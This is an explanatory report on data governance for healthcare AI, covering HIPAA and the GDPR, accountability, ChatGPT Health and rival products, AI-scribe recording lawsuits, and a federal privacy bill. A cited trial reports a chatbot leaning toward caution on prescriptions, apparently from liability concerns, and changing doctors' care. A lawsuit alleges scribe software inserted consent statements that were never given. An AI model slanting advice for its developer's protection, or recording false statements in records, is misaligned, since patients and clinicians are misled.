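# Data governance for AI in healthcare: accountability among developers, clinicians and institutions, and control over patient data

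## Who handles patient data in health AI, and what accountability and sovereignty mean

Data governance in healthcare AI is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine who may use which patient data, for what purpose, and who is accountable for the result. Hospitals, insurers and researchers have shared medical records under privacy laws and professional codes for decades. Generative AI, software that produces new text or images using patterns learned from many examples, has made data governance harder. These systems learn from patient records, take in more patient data each time someone uses them, and produce text that can influence treatment. The company that supplies the software often handles the data as well, so disputes over control of the records and responsibility for mistakes tend to involve the same contracts.

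### One record, four steps

For example, a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes might attend a hospital clinic in the United States. Her record would hold coded fields, such as blood sugar results and prescriptions, and years of clinicians' free-text notes about her symptoms, job and family.

Patient data first enters an AI system through training, when a developer, the company or team that builds the system, wants to use records held by a hospital. The hospital can send a copy, usually after removing names and other identifiers, or have the developer work inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved users analyse records without taking them away. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in many patients' notes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its behaviour) to make the correct word more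 likely. The result is a file of parameters, which the developer typically keeps. The file is not a list of records, but a model can retain fragments of some of them, a problem known as memorisation.

The hospital decides whether to release the data, and the developer decides which records to use and what the model is for. Patients often have no say in these decisions. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the privacy rules under the health privacy law HIPAA, counts removing identifiers from patient data as one of a hospital's "health care operations", which don't require patients' permission.

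At her next appointment the clinic uses an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In this input step, the software combines the conversation with the developer's standing instructions and sometimes with material from her record, such as recent lab results. This input usually goes to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Some hospitals keep the model on their own machines instead, which Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, present as a way to secure the data. The hospital, which chose the product and signed the contract, is the deployer, the body that puts an AI system to use. The clinician decides when to switch the scribe on. Neither she nor her doctor can easily see how much of her record the software can reach, which depends on the hospital's settings and the developer's design.

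The software's draft note may contain errors, such as forty units of insulin when the doctor said fourteen. Nakamura and colleagues describe a workflow meant to catch them, in which the clinician checks the draft for misheard words, adds findings the software missed, and approves the text. The note then enters the record and the system logs the approval. They consider approval the weak point because fluent, well-organised text lowers a reader's guard, so a clinician may miss a swap of left and right, or of milligrams and grams. One remedy they suggest is to let the doctor click on a sentence and hear the audio behind it. The clinician formally decides what the note says, and the hospital holds the signed version, but the developer's choice of model and review screen affects how likely a tired doctor is to notice an error.

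The last step is reuse. The developer may still hold the recording, the draft and the doctor's corrections, which are especially useful for training because they show where the model went wrong. Whether the developer may keep them depends largely on its contract with the hospital. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) allows a contractor to remove identifiers from patient data on a hospital's behalf only if their agreement authorises it. The signed note can also go into the training data for a later model, including the mistaken forty if nobody caught it.

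### Who answers, and to whom

People who discuss health AI online seem to worry more about mistakes than about leaks. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit discussions of security, privacy and trust in health AI from January 2020 to March 2026. Nearly a third concerned human oversight and about 30% clinical safety, compared with 13% for training on health data and less than 1% for sharing data with third parties. The 14 Reddit communities include clinicians and students as well as patients, and a language model did most of the sorting, so these figures should not be read as a poll of patients. Posters repeatedly asked who is accountable when the AI gets something wrong.

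In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A claim that a party is accountable should therefore specify who answers, to whom, about what, and with what possible consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences. An organisation that publishes information about itself is transparent, but it is not accountable under this definition if no particular body is entitled to question it. For the same reason, a developer's public report on its model's accuracy does not on its own make the developer accountable.

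The insulin error shows how many such relationships one note can create. The doctor answers to a licensing board for whether they checked the draft to professional standards, and could lose their licence. The developer answers to the hospital for the product's performance, and could lose the contract. The patient can sue if she collapses after a colleague prescribes from the note, and a court may order someone to pay. This legal duty to compensate for harm is called liability. Liability is one form of accountability, but a hospital may settle a claim without explaining anything, and a board may discipline a doctor whose mistake hurt nobody.

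Professional responsibility is the clinician's own duty to use trained judgement for the patient, and it applies before anything has gone wrong. Professional bodies write the codes and other members of the profession judge breaches, whereas courts apply statutes and precedent. Bovens gives medical errors as the typical case of individual accountability, because a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far one physician's own performance met the standard. This approach works less well when the physician's error is failing to notice someone else's mistake.

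Bovens calls the general difficulty the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold to account. One solution is to hold the organisation to account as a whole and let it assign blame internally. This helps inside a hospital, but much less when different organisations are responsible for the recording, the model and the signature. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) apply Bovens's scheme to the whole chain from data collection to treatment and find no governing body that oversees all of it. Hospitals, AI companies and data handlers each answer to their own authorities, and accountability for the final decision often falls on the clinician.

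Bagave and colleagues think this is unfair because, as older work on moral responsibility argues, a person needs some control over a decision and enough understanding of it to be answerable for it. A model whose reasoning nobody can fully explain undermines that understanding. They propose that the developer's team and the clinicians share accountability for the decision. They acknowledge that the proposal is theoretical, and it is incomplete by Bovens's test, because a shared duty to answer still requires a forum with power over everyone who shares it. A court can sometimes be that forum, but only after an injury and only if someone sues.

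### Three claims to control

Accountability concerns what someone has done with data, while data sovereignty is the claim of a person, community or state to decide in advance how data about it is used and under whose law. The most familiar claims come from individual patients, who may want to see their records, move them, or keep them from companies they distrust. Communities make a similar claim because records reveal information, such as inherited risks or local rates of a stigmatised disease, about people who never agreed to share anything. Indigenous peoples have pressed this claim hardest. States claim authority over data about their residents or on their territory, and may insist that it stay on domestic servers.

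These claims can conflict over a single record. Suppose the woman with diabetes belongs to an Indigenous nation and wants to give her genome and medical history to a foreign developer that is building a diabetes model. Her nation's council objects because her genome also describes her relatives and the results could stigmatize the whole nation as unhealthy. The government does not object to the research but forbids exporting genetic data. Her signed consent settles the matter only if her claim outranks the other two, which is the point in dispute. Neither HIPAA in the United States nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union, the two privacy laws that matter most here, gives a community as such the right to refuse.

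### What HIPAA and the GDPR cover

HIPAA, which dates from 1996, applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert claims data between formats, and healthcare providers that send claims or similar transactions electronically. Business associates are contractors that handle patient data for a covered entity. They must sign a contract that limits what they do with the data, and they are also directly liable under some of the rules. HHS states that an organisation in neither group does not have to comply. Most consumer health apps fall outside both groups.

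The GDPR has applied to personal data in any sector since May 2018, and the UK kept it in its own law as the UK GDPR. Under both, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. For an AI scribe, the hospital is normally the controller and the scribe's developer the processor. If the developer starts using the recordings to train its own products for its own ends, it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties, because it has chosen the purpose.

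| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Covered entities and their business associates | Controllers and processors in any sector, including foreign firms that serve or monitor people in the EU |
| What data it protects | Identifiable health information that those bodies hold | Any information about an identifiable person, with stricter conditions for health data |
| Basic patient rights | See and copy records, request corrections, obtain a list of some disclosures | See and copy data, correct it and, with exceptions, have it erased or object to its use |
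| De-identified data | Free of restriction once the holder has used an approved method | Exempt only if truly anonymous; coded data stays protected for anyone who can trace it back to the person |

HIPAA's patient rights have gaps that matter for AI. The list of disclosures that patients can request omits those made for treatment, payment or health care operations, so the woman with diabetes would learn little from it about where her data had gone. She may ask the hospital to restrict such uses, but the hospital may decline. Her right to see her record is about to get stronger. HHS issued a new rule on 19 November 2026. The rule adopts much of a proposal from January 2021 (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). It halves the deadline for handing over records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).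 The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply.

The two laws differ most on de-identified data, meaning records without names and other identifiers. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, full dates, phone numbers and most geographic detail below the state level, and must not actually know that what remains could identify someone. Under the other, a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. HHS acknowledged in its 2012 guidance that the remaining risk under either method "is not zero". Yet the privacy rule places no limits on what anyone then does with the data, including selling it or training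 AI on it.

Under the GDPR, whether data is personal depends on whether anyone could reasonably trace it to a person, not on a fixed list of identifiers. A record that carries a code in place of a name remains personal data for whoever holds the key. Records that a US hospital could release freely may therefore still fall under the law in Europe.

### Where generative systems strain these laws

Both laws fit a database best, where each fact sits in a labelled field that the holder can look up, correct or delete, but clinical conversations and notes have no such fields. Free text was already a problem in HHS's 2012 guidance on de-identification. HHS advised that a hospital must remove a mention that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, but may keep "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether it refers to her home or to the site of a car accident. HHS also said that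 a hospital does not "know" its own data is traceable merely because it has read studies on re-identification, and need not presume that every recipient has the skill to re-identify patients. That skill was scarce in 2012. Software that can read thousands of notes and piece together their clues makes it seem much less safe to assume that recipients lack it. Recordings add another difficulty, because hospitals are generally expected under HIPAA to use the minimum data a task needs (treatment is a partial exception), and nobody can trim a live conversation in advance to the relevant parts.

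The output of generative models is a separate problem. Unlike a database, which returns what somebody stored in it, a generative model composes sentences, some of which are false or are inferences about a patient that no clinician wrote down. A patient can use the right to correct a record to fix the forty units of insulin once the figure is in the signed note, but that right doesn't extend to the model, which may produce the same figure again. A hospital also cannot list in advance every use of a system that will respond to almost any question.

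Training is the hardest use of patient data to govern because it cannot easily be undone. A hospital can quickly delete a row from a table, but one patient's notes change a vast number of model parameters by tiny amounts, mixed in with the effects of everyone else's. The only sure way to remove them is to train again without them. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but it is difficult to prove that such a method has removed everything. HIPAA requires a hospital that corrects a record to make reasonable efforts to tell those it knows may rely on the old version to the patient's harm. Another clinic can then amend its file, but a developer that trained on the old version has no file to amend. If the hospital removed the patient's name first, the developer may not even know which notes were theirs.

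## ChatGPT Health: medical records outside US health privacy law

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that lets people in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask questions about them. OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate under HIPAA when it offers the feature to the public, so HIPAA doesn't protect the copies of records it receives. Consumer protection law, a few state laws and OpenAI's own promises apply instead, and OpenAI changed those promises twice in 2026.

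### From a waiting list to every US adult

More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). ChatGPT Health let users link their hospital records, Apple Health and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal. For the hospital records, OpenAI relied on b.well, a company whose network gathers people's records from many providers. Only a small group from a waiting list got access at first, and OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

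Four other companies released similar products within three months. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, and Amazon released Health AI to members of its clinic chain One Medical on 22 January. Microsoft released Copilot Health on 12 March, and Perplexity released Perplexity Health on 19 March. *The health AI agent rush*, by Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compares all five products. All five companies reach records through intermediaries such as b.well and HealthEx, and at launch they all promised to store health conversations separately and not to train on health data. Christakis found that none of these consumer products operates as a HIPAA covered entity.

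OpenAI opened its feature to US adults on 23 July. By then it had dropped the separate space, because more than 70% of health conversations among early users were happening elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). With the user's permission, the chatbot could now draw on connected records in any conversation, for example to account for an allergy when someone asked for a restaurant recommendation. On 19 November OpenAI extended the feature to Android phones, desktop computers and its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It also added preventive-care reminders, according to *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026).

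### How a record leaves HIPAA

Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes wants help understanding her blood sugar results. In ChatGPT she finds her hospital, signs in with her patient-portal account and agrees to share her record. Legally, she is using her HIPAA right to a copy of the record, which lets her direct the hospital to send it to an app of her choice. *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 strengthens her position by penalising "information blocking", meaning practices that obstruct access to electronic records, and that healthcare organisations must maintain standard software interfaces through which apps can fetch records. The government had received over 1,600 complaints about blocking by February 2026. HHS also pursues providers that fail to hand records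 over, and on 27 August it announced its 55th such enforcement action, a settlement with the company Azul Vision.

Next, b.well collects her records. Its channels include providers' own interfaces, regional and national exchange networks, Medicare, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and pharmacy and laboratory networks, according to Paubox (2026), a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers. b.well also collects free-text clinical notes. If her clinic's AI scribe wrote forty units of insulin instead of fourteen, ChatGPT may receive the wrong dose.

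Her hospital can't block the transfer just because it distrusts the app. Under HHS guidance, a hospital generally may not refuse to send a record to an app the patient has chosen if it can readily produce the record in the format the app uses. This applies even if the app will share her data for research or store it without encryption. Once an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate has the record, HIPAA stops applying to that copy. The hospital's original stays protected, and the hospital isn't liable under HIPAA for what happens to the copy. If the hospital had supplied the app to its patients, the developer would be its business associate and the hospital could be liable for a leak, but here OpenAI is acting for the woman, not the hospital.

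From then on, OpenAI's terms govern her copy. If she disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has entered a conversation stays until she deletes that conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. Telling ChatGPT that her dose is fourteen units corrects her profile there but not the hospital's record. Her record may also describe relatives, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and they haven't agreed to the sharing.

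The access rules address the trouble patients have long had getting their own records, but they put duties on whoever releases a record and almost none on whoever receives it.

OpenAI also sells versions for use under HIPAA. Hospitals can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare under a business associate agreement and can control the encryption keys. OpenAI doesn't offer this agreement for the consumer feature. The hospital agreement doesn't cover every function. For example, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes scheduled tasks that start automatically in response to activity in a connected app. OpenAI turns these off by default and tells customers not to use them for patient data.

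The hospital versions are gaining similar access to records. In September 2026 OpenAI announced tools that connect ChatGPT to patient records with a healthcare organisation's authorisation (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November it added agents that operate healthcare software, according to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. HIPAA applies if the woman's doctor enters her results in the hospital's version, but not if she enters them in her own account.

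### What still binds the company

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead people about their data. In 2023 GoodRx, a telemedicine and drug-coupon company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after sharing users' prescription and health information with Facebook and Google despite promising not to. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, explains that HIPAA never applied to GoodRx. The main rules that apply to consumer health chatbots each have gaps.

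| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | No unfair or deceptive conduct, including broken privacy promises | Sets few privacy duties of its own, so much depends on what a company has promised; individuals cannot sue under it |
| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule, updated in 2024 to address health apps | Notice to users and the FTC after a breach, including a disclosure that users did not authorise | Uses and disclosures that users agreed to |
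| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Generally, consent to collect health data and separate consent to share it; consumers can sue | People with no connection to the state; limited help for a user who consents without reading the terms |
| Nevada's consumer health data law | Similar consent rules | Private lawsuits |

Other state privacy laws add to this list, so a user's protection depends partly on where she lives. Washington's law is the strongest of the four for an individual because she can enforce it herself, but it is largely untested, as the first case under it dates from 2025.

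These laws also offer little protection when a company changes owner. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data became an asset in a court-supervised sale. OpenAI says it doesn't sell personal data, but its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) reserves the right to disclose data "in connection with a business transaction".

Courts can also demand the data. Christakis notes that a court has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of chat logs in a copyright case, and that none of the five companies encrypts health conversations in a way that prevents the company itself from reading them. Hospitals must obey court orders too, but chat logs may contain fears and symptoms that a patient never told a doctor.

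### Promises and their revision

OpenAI argues that people's health information is scattered across portals, apps and paper, and that they should be able to combine it if they choose. Users can ask health questions without connecting their records. Christakis takes seriously the safety argument that general advice can harm patients when it ignores their medicines or allergies. US doctors partly accept this argument. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 68% were comfortable with patients using AI for medication questions, though 49% opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results.

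OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January with separate storage, extra encryption and a commitment not to train its models on health conversations. The next day Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, objected that the company "can change the terms of its service at any time" (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, made the similar point that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data (Axios, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026).

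Geoghegan's warning proved correct within the year. In July OpenAI still promised not to train on conversations that used connected records, whatever training setting the user had chosen. Its notice updated on 19 November said that it may use such conversations and derived content to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The stated aim was to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". The default permission also changed. In July ChatGPT showed a prompt before using connected records, unless the user had switched prompts off. By December the default was a general setting called "Allow low-risk actions", which appears to let the software read records without a prompt each time.

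OpenAI still doesn't train on the synced records, and users can turn off training on their conversations. But a conversation about a lab result will usually contain the result, so excluding the records protects users less than it seems to. Because training is hard to undo, turning it off later may not help with conversations OpenAI has already used.

Public promises have some legal force because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, regulators may enforce what a company has said about extra protection. But it is easy to read too much into them. Christakis points out that a pledge not to train "foundation models" (the large general models behind these products) does not rule out product analytics and other kinds of learning. Amazon, for instance, says it trains on "abstracted patterns" without directly identifying information.

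Users also have little control over which parts of a record they share. Austria, a former critical care nurse who teaches health data privacy, says patients can't readily share a cholesterol test while withholding psychiatric notes from the same hospital. If they do withhold records, the chatbot may give a confident answer based on an incomplete chart. OpenAI said in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an early help page, that answers could cite a user's records, but citations don't show which records are missing. Austria wants every answer to carry a "record coverage statement" listing the sources and dates searched and the categories the patient excluded.

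### Tests of the advice

OpenAI has tested its own models extensively. Before the January launch, more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. The company's HealthBench test scores answers against physician-written criteria. In July, OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. These tests measure the quality of answers but not what patients do with them or what happens at the next appointment.

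*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured those later effects, though with a chatbot other than ChatGPT Health, in a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The team randomly divided physicians into two groups. Half the patients booked with physicians in one group got free access to a chatbot before the visit, while none of the other group's patients did. This let the team compare patients with and without access who saw the same physician, and check whether physicians began treating their other patients differently.

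The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot shifted care in the same direction, lowering the chance of receiving any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raising the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

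Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so these averages understate its effect on users. If access changed care only through use, prescriptions fell by about 27 points among users (4.6 divided by 0.17), and testing rose by about 16 points. The effects were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' input, and the team found no sign of them in patients without access. Total spending did not change.

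Patients with access reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow medical advice. Their physicians also found them less compliant, but easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. A developer whose chatbot recommends a drug could be blamed for a bad reaction, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models do list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. But the experiment did not compare chatbots with and without such safeguards, so it shows that the advice changed care but not why the advice leaned that way. It also cannot show whether patients were better off. Fewer antibiotics may be an improvement where doctors overprescribe, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. Return visits within two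 weeks fell by 1.2 points, but that result was only marginally significant.

The finding matters for accountability even if the advice was good. A developer with no role in the consultation changed what doctors prescribed by making choices about caution that the doctors had no say in.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and California's AB 489

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, spent weeks asking ChatGPT about his symptoms before he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, on 13 July 2025. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home. Austria describes the complaint Winters filed against OpenAI on 22 July 2026, the day before the company opened ChatGPT Health to all US adults. Winters alleges that the chatbot called a new tenderness "not something dangerous". He is asking the court to pause OpenAI's healthcare products, including Health,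 until independent auditors have examined them. He used an earlier version of ChatGPT with no medical records connected, so his case won't settle whether access to records makes the advice safer.

A doctor who gave such reassurance might face a malpractice claim and review by a licensing board. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and say their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. The US law firm Epstein Becker Green concludes that users rely on those answers largely at their own risk and have limited legal recourse. Cases like Winters's will test that conclusion. In the EU, new product liability rules expressly treat software as a product.

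Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide or a failure to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

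The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI from using terms, phrases or design features that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. A company could not, for example, call its chatbot "Doctor" if that led users to think a licensed physician was answering. State licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations, which gives them power over companies they would not normally oversee. The law doesn't require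 the advice to be accurate.

### The bill to extend health privacy to apps

The main federal proposal to close the gap is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, introduced it in November 2025. The Senate health committee, which Cassidy chairs, approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026.

The bill would protect health information based on what it reveals rather than who holds it. People could see, correct and move the data a company holds about them, and have it deleted within 30 days. Companies would need written permission to sell the data, and could not collect or keep more than is reasonably necessary. The law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) adds that the bill would not accept HIPAA's "safe harbor" method alone as sufficient de-identification, and would ban re-identification.

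The committee also strengthened the provision on AI. The original text called for HHS guidance on how much health data AI systems may use, while the rewritten version would require binding rules within a year of enactment. Budhraja (2026), of the health data company Sahha, notes in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* that the rules would cover data used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. Because they would cover operation, the rules could limit how much of a record ChatGPT Health reads to answer a question, as well as what OpenAI trains on.

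The same rewrite removed a provision that would have applied directly to the diabetic woman. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* summarises the earlier text, which required a company receiving her record through her right of access to tell her that HIPAA no longer protected it. Without that notice, a patient could still connect her record without realising that it had lost this protection. The committee also dropped a requirement for apps that generate wellness data, such as step counts, to give users a similar warning and a chance to opt out.

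Patients could not sue under the bill, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and HHS. Stronger state laws, including Washington's, would remain in force. Most of the bill's protections would depend on rules that HHS would have 18 months to write and that opponents could challenge in court. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an HHS rule protecting reproductive health records, about a year after the department issued it. The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that the bill would give HHS a stronger legal basis by granting it explicit authority, but predicts that cautious agencies would write narrow rules that treat a fertility log and a step count alike.

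The Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the committee's vote. Austria wants Congress to go further and require consent for each use, deletion when a patient withdraws consent, and the record coverage statement. The full Senate and the House still need to pass the bill, and the president needs to sign it. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

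## AI scribes in the consulting room: consent, recordings and vendors

AI scribes normally fall under HIPAA, unlike ChatGPT Health, because the hospital buys the software and the developer signs a business associate agreement. Patients have nevertheless filed at least four lawsuits over scribes since November 2025. They mainly complain that nobody asked permission to record them, which is covered by wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws, some of them stricter than HIPAA. All four suits concern software from Abridge, a Pittsburgh company. In a separate case in Washington State, a patient asked for the recording of her own visit and lost.

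### From audio to signed note

To use Abridge, a clinician opens a smartphone app and places the phone between themselves and the patient, according to Sisson in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* The app sends the audio to outside servers, where speech-recognition software transcribes it and a language model turns the transcript into a draft clinical note. With early scribes, the recording and draft typically went first to a third-party company for human review. Gerke and Simon (2025) write in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that newer versions skip that step. The clinician then corrects and signs the draft.

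The process produces four files. The vendor (the developer in its role as the hospital's supplier) usually holds the first two.

| File | Where it usually sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the visit | Servers that the vendor runs or rents | Often a short period; a Sharp HealthCare clinic allegedly told one patient about a month |
| Transcript | The vendor's servers | Depends on the contract; the vendor may be able to keep a de-identified copy |
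| Draft note | The vendor's system, then the hospital's record system for review | Until the clinician edits and signs it, though the vendor may keep a copy |
| Signed note | The hospital's electronic health record | For years, as the official account of the visit |

Patients ordinarily see only the signed note, which is how the first plaintiff learned that a clinic had recorded him.

### Four lawsuits over one product

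Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. According to his notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented, but he says neither happened. His complaint, described in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), alleges that Abridge's software automatically inserted such statements into charts. He also alleges that when he contacted the clinic, it apologised, confirmed the recording, and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

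Saucedo sued Sharp in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. He relies on California's recording law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and on the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), which requires written authorisation for many disclosures of medical information. He seeks damages, corrections to medical records, and an order barring use of the tool without proper consent. The suit was one of the first known against a health system over an AI scribe, according to Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

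Saucedo's lawsuit is a proposed class action, so a judge must certify the patients in his position as a class before he can represent them. According to an estimate in the complaint, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients since introducing the tool in April 2025. California law allows $5,000 per violation, so one unlawful recording of each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. Sharp says that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities at all times" and that it cannot comment on pending litigation. The case was still open in April 2026, according to eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

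That month, three patients sued two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), by the patients' law firm, Potter Handy, focuses on how the health systems set up the tool. It alleges that they had no standard procedure for asking patients for consent, gave clinicians no required script, and provided no reliable light or sound to show that recording was under way. It also alleges that they never obtained written authorisations that named Abridge as the recipient, stated the purpose and told patients they could withdraw. The patients propose a nationwide class and a California subclass, both of which would include anyone recorded after refusing.

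The complaint makes five claims, under the California recording law, the CMIA, the state's unfair competition law, the federal Wiretap Act and the common law of privacy. Sutter says it evaluates its technology carefully and uses it "in accordance with applicable laws and regulations". Alston & Bird notes that Abridge is not a defendant and describes the case as at an early stage, with its allegations untested.

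The other two suits came in autumn 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* that one alleges healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. It concerns Allegheny Health Network, a 14-hospital system owned by Highmark Health, which also sells health insurance. When Abridge (2025) announced its agreement with Highmark, the plans included both note-taking and a tool for prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of treatment, "at the point of conversation". A patient who agrees to let software take a doctor's notes may not expect it to inform an insurer's decision too.

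Pennsylvania also requires all parties' consent, but patients who sue may have to describe their visits in detail. In February 2026 a federal judge there dismissed a claim under the same law against Penn Highlands Healthcare over tracking software on its website. The judge found that the patients had not given the "specifics" of how they used the site (Inside Class Actions, *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools*, 2026). Patients suing over a scribe may find it easier to give such details if their notes show which visits the software recorded.

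The fourth suit, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, is in federal court. The lead plaintiff is the parent of two children who received care there, including mental health services. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that "no one told them" the tool was listening. The complaint also alleges that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products, making families' private disclosures "raw materials" for AI, and that some consent discussions did not mention AI training. The parent wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools are secure and HIPAA-compliant.

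*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) says the Dayton case has class-action status. That is probably a mistake, because judges normally certify a class only after both sides have gathered evidence and argued over it, and news of this suit broke in late November. Canadian Healthcare Network, in *U.S. hospital faces possible class action over ambient AI scribe wiretapping* (2026), calls what appears to be the same suit a proposed class action.

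### Why HIPAA compliance is not a defence to a recording claim

HIPAA regulates what hospitals and their contractors do with patient information. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains that drafting notes counts as part of health care operations, so HIPAA allows a hospital with a valid business associate agreement to send audio to Abridge without asking the patient. The Sutter complaint does not allege any HIPAA violation. Recording laws apply earlier, when someone captures the conversation, and a recording made without the required consent is unlawful however securely the hospital stores it. HIPAA is also a minimum standard, so a state may protect patients more strictly, and its hospitals must then comply with both laws.

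| Law | Whose agreement it requires | What patients can claim |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Nobody's, if the vendor is a business associate working for the hospital | Nothing directly; patients cannot sue under it |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Generally one party to the conversation | Up to $10,000, according to the Sutter complaint |
| California's recording law | Every party to a confidential conversation | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more |
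| California's CMIA | The patient's, in writing, unless an exception applies | $1,000 for a negligent release without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |

The federal act gives these patients the weakest claim because the doctor is a party to the conversation and can consent alone. The main exception to this rule covers recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to coach colleagues on selling patients long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the act. On 13 January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the dental company Heartland Dental and its phone provider RingCentral. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the plaintiff had relied on the federal act alone.

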